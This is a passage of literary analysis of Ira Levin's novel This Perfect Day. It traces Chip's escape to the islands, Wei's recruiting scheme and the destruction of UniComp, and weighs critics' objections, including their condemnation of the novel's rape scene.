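The group's members have all taken new names, including King, Lilac, Snowflake, Leopard, Hush and Sparrow. Snowflake thinks Chip should be Tiger or Pirate, but he prefers the name he has. They meet to curse Uni, smoke tobacco and have sex with partners they choose themselves. They teach Chip to behave as if his dose were too strong, so that UniComp will lower it. It works, and he starts an affair with Snowflake, though he really wants Lilac, who is King's girlfriend.

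With a clearer head, Chip wants to do more than smoke. He suggests destroying Uni, starting a revolution or at least escaping, but the group's leader tells him to settle for a pipe and a few jokes.

Chip next finds old history books in a museum storeroom. They confuse him until a friend in the group suggests that the Family has taught them things that aren't true. He and Lilac then find blue patches covering some of the islands on the museum's old maps, and those islands are also missing from modern maps. They wonder whether incurables live there. King calls the idea nonsense, but Chip finds out that King has already had dealings with incurables. King may have lied because he stood to lose both his comfortable life and Lilac.

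Before Chip can tell Lilac, his adviser sees through his act. The authorities capture the group and drug everyone back into docility except King, who kills himself first. But Chip now knows there is somewhere to escape to.

### The second waking and the rape

Some years later an earthquake delays Chip's treatment, and he begins to remember Lilac and the islands. A leaf-shaped dry patch on a wet stone gives him a better idea than trying again to persuade UniComp to lower his dose. He covers his arm so that the drug never reaches the skin, and for the first time in his life he is completely untreated.

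He finds Lilac, who is fully treated again and doesn't want to leave, and kidnaps her. He rapes her while she is his captive. The Fiction Addiction's blog review *This Perfect Day* rejects the excuse that an older novel might be vaguer about consent, because Chip holds Lilac down while she begs him to stop and tries to get away. According to TV Tropes, she first hits him in the groin. As her treatments wear off, she remembers the islands and goes with him willingly. She regards the rape as natural, forgives him and later marries him.

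This is the first of Walton's two criticisms in Reactor. She finds the scene especially bad because men and women in the Family are otherwise equal. Her main complaint is that the novel then presents Chip's obsession with Lilac as a good thing, one of the forces that lead him to freedom, and that Lilac "settles down and loves him back". Thomcat (2026), a reader reviewing the book on Worlds Without End, similarly calls the turn from rape to relationship clumsy and thinks it didn't belong.

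Walton's criticism stands because Levin doesn't let the rape matter. Chip faces no punishment for it, and Lilac, who had been an active and inquisitive dissident, explains it away for him. A defender of Levin might say that the scene shows the harm of coming off the treatments, since Chip has lost his docility and the first person to suffer for it is the woman he says he loves. If Levin had treated the rape as important, that could have been a serious idea, and it would have given Wei a very good argument later on.

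### An island called Liberty

On their way to the coast, Chip and Lilac have to avoid other members, who would "help" them by turning them in. At the shore they find no boat, and a haze settles in. Chip wonders whether Uni made it on purpose (page 210). Then a boat turns up on the beach, and he suspects a trap because it is "too convenient" (page 211). He is more or less right, because UniComp's planners have arranged for people who get this far to reach the islands. He won't understand why for a long time.

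They sail across the Mediterranean, now called the Sea of Eternal Peace, to Majorca. A man comes out to meet them, pretends to welcome them, then steals their boat at gunpoint and leaves them floating in the sea. They are rescued by Dover, who works for an organisation called Immigrants' Assistance.

The island's official name is Liberty, and a military dictator, General Costanza, runs it. Nobody there has to take treatments, and people can choose their work, marry whom they like and live as long as they can. But the natives keep the immigrants poor and deny them political rights. The natives call the immigrants "steelies", after their bracelets, and call mainland members "dummies". The immigrants call the natives "Lunkies" when no native can hear.

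Riggenbach blames the immigrants' poverty on government interference in the economy, which favours people with political connections. TV Tropes, which also describes a lawless island in the Falklands, draws the gloomier conclusion that nobody can solve the Family's problems without creating the islands' problems, or the reverse. Riggenbach's explanation fits Liberty better. The immigrants there are poor mainly because a dictatorship discriminates against them, and many untreated societies have had no dictatorship.

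Chip marries Lilac, and they are expecting a child when he begins to work out why incurables can escape to the islands. The patches on the maps were easy to find, and the boat was waiting on the beach. Uni could surely stop people from reaching the islands if it were programmed to, so it must be letting incurables go there to keep them away from everyone else. Dover, who turns out to have his own reasons for encouraging this idea, also describes the islands as prisons.

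Chip tells a gathering of islanders that they can't just adjust themselves "to this prison". One of them, a radical by local standards, replies that "Accepting and adjusting is all that's possible" and that Chip should be grateful for his wife, the coming child and a little freedom. The leader of the secret group told him almost the same thing on the mainland. Karl, who has also escaped and now calls himself Ashi, warns him that people have tried to fight Uni before, "A dozen times" (page 240), and none of them has ever come back.

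Chip goes ahead anyway. He raises money for a small group, mostly from the general's sister Julia, whom Raico's 1975 review describes as an "uptight Christian businesswoman". She calls the computer "a monster straight out of hell" (page 249). Chip agrees, "at least the way it is now". He tells her he wants to find out whether they could change its programming instead of destroying it, because it wouldn't be so bad if "the Family were running it". Papa Jan had told him much the same thing when Chip was ten.

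Before Chip leaves, he and Lilac wonder whether there are spies on the island. Chip decides there can't be, because anyone secretly on Uni's side "would need treatments to stay that way" (page 264). This is his worst mistake, and he makes it because he has spent so long thinking about the drugs that he can't imagine anybody serving Uni with a clear head.

### Under the mountain

The group plans to get in through Papa Jan's tunnel and blow up the plant that cools UniComp. Just as they reach the computer, Dover pulls a gun on the others. He is a "shepherd", the programmers' term for someone they send to the islands to join each group of attackers and make sure it fails.

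Accounts of the book differ on how many attackers get that far. Riggenbach counts Chip and one other, who must be Karl, since Karl was on Liberty before the attack and is arguing with Chip beneath UniComp on page 310. Dover makes three, but Riggenbach presumably leaves him out because he was never really attacking.

Dover takes his prisoners to a hidden city several storeys underground, beside the Lake of Universal Brotherhood, formerly Lake Geneva. The programmers live there in silk and fine wool, eat very well and don't die at 62. Their leader is Wei Li Chun, the last of the four founders. He has stayed alive by having his head transplanted onto one young body after another, most recently an athlete's. Levin foreshadows this early on, when Chip and Lilac read an old novel in which an elderly man gets a transplant to prolong his life.

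Wei welcomes the attackers, because the whole escape has been a test. The Family needs some people who can think for themselves, but the treatments make them rare. So the programmers leave a few ways out for members who overcome the drugs on their own, let them gather on the islands, and wait for the best of them to come back with explosives. Anyone who gets as far as UniComp must be determined, resourceful and good at leading. Wei offers them a share in the government, which is why none of the earlier attackers returned.

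Walton admires this twist, and it does explain much that had looked like luck or bad security. The arrangement also neutralizes the opposition, because each generation's most capable rebels end up running the system they set out to destroy, and the people they leave behind on Liberty conclude that rebellion is hopeless.

### Wei's defence

Raico calls Wei a "civilized and witty swine", and Wei does make a good case. Over a steak dinner, he begins by admitting that the arrangement "seems wrong at first" (page 306), but argues that somebody has to make the final decisions for the Family and treated members can't. Chip asks why the Family can't decide for itself. Wei answers that without treatments people would be mean and aggressive, driven mostly by "Selfishness and fear", and reminds Chip, "you had a sample on your island".

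Chip can't easily dismiss this. On Liberty he has seen a thief leave two refugees adrift and a dictator keep people like him in poverty. He has also raped a woman soon after coming off his own treatments. The Family has ended war and hunger. If people need treatments to live together in peace, and treated people can't govern, then a few untreated people must govern them, and it seems sensible to choose the ablest.

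Wei also says of perfection, "We're not there yet, but some day we will be" (page 309), and he expects breeding to have replaced the drugs by then. Karl, whom the Family once refused a notebook, now sides with Wei. He tells Chip that any system the Family set up for itself would be "a lot less efficient than Uni is" (page 310).

Chip says little in reply, and soon he has good reason to keep quiet. When Wei offers to have Chip's green eye changed to match the brown one, Chip says he doesn't think it necessary. Wei is shocked, and says that an imperfection surgeons can remedy is one "we must never accept". Chip thinks there is nothing wrong with the eye. The disagreement is small, but it shows that Wei equates perfection with uniformity, since Chip sees perfectly well and the surgery would only make him match.

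Chip could have given Wei better answers. Liberty is a poor sample of free people, because the programmers themselves have filled it with fugitives who arrive with nothing. It also has a dictator, so it is weak evidence that people govern themselves badly when everyone has a say.

The bigger problem is that the programmers are untreated too. If untreated people are selfish, Wei has to explain why the programmers aren't. His test doesn't show that they're unselfish, because it selects for cunning and determination, which selfish people can also have. If anything, its last step selects for selfishness, since the recruits came to free eight billion people and pass by accepting a luxurious apartment instead.

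### Would Wei still need the islands?

Walton also criticizes the plot. Wei says he plans to get rid of the islands one day, but his programmers come from the islands. She argues that if the scheme is necessary now, "it ought to remain necessary".

Wei answers this in the same speech, when he looks forward to "a corps of ever-living programmers so that the islands too can be unified" (page 309). He needs recruits only until he has enough programmers who never die. The islands also serve as a place to put incurables, but there won't be any more of those if the geneticists succeed. Both reasons for keeping the islands would disappear at about the same time, so Wei isn't contradicting himself.

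It may still be a bad plan. Even people who don't age can have accidents, and a Family bred for docility couldn't supply replacements. The same few people would also govern for centuries, with nobody new to tell them they were wrong. Walton's criticism therefore applies to Wei's judgement more than to Levin's plot.

### Who rules, UniComp or Wei?

For most of the novel, UniComp seems to have a will of its own. Members thank it, Julia hates it, and Chip suspects it of sending the haze. Eijmael thinks it has become unclear whether people operate the computer or serve it. That fits what Chip knows on Liberty, but not what he learns when he meets Wei.

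Wei tells Chip that untreated people make the "ultimate decisions", but the programmers only do administrative work, and Wei reserves the right to program Uni for himself. UniComp must settle billions of details that no human looks at, such as who gets which job in which city, but it follows aims that Wei has set. Chip had partly understood this years earlier, when he worked out the truth about death at 62 and said that Uni was "programmed for efficiency" (page 118), but he didn't ask who had programmed it.

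Nothing in the story requires UniComp to want anything. According to TV Tropes, the computer does exactly what its designers built it to do. Thomcat felt that Levin was leaning towards an artificial intelligence and then chose "programmers with ultimate power" instead. Even the computer's defenders are human. Dover stops the first attack with a gun, and Wei tries to stop the second with his bare hands.

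### The end of UniComp

Chip cautiously tries to confide in one or two people under the mountain, without success, and decides to trust nobody. He sets out to win Wei's confidence and even lets the surgeons replace his green eye. After nine months, a new group of attackers arrives from the islands. While the programmers are welcoming them, Chip slips away with the newcomers' explosives. Wei's recruiting scheme depends on letting people bring bombs within reach of UniComp, so a single failure could destroy the computer.

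Wei catches up with Chip and they fight. A shot hits Wei, and before he dies he says that "there's joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one". Chip then blows up the computer. On his way to the surface he repeats the remark about joy to an angry programmer and adds, "Everything else was rationalization. And self-deception."

Chip draws his conclusion a little too quickly. Wei's last words refute only part of what he said at dinner, since a man can enjoy power and still be right about how to use it. The part they refute is about selfishness, because Wei justified his rule by saying that other people couldn't be trusted to think of anyone but themselves. He was also enjoying something he had taken from everyone else, since LPK reduces joy, among other things.

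The explosion also ends Chip's old hope of reprogramming UniComp for the Family. He never learned how to program it, and the only person who was allowed to program it is dead. If he had kept the machine running, the other programmers would probably have taken it over, or he would have had to rule in Wei's place.

Levin shows very little of the harm that UniComp's destruction does to the members. Eight billion people depend on it for their food, their work and permission to go through a door. Their treatments will also stop, so nearly everyone on Earth will wake up at once, as painfully as Chip did but without a secret group to explain what is happening. However, UniComp will no longer kill people at 62.

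The novel ends before anyone knows how many people have died or been saved. Chip is flying by helicopter to Majorca, where he hopes Lilac and their son are waiting, and he sees rain fall during the day for the first time in his life.
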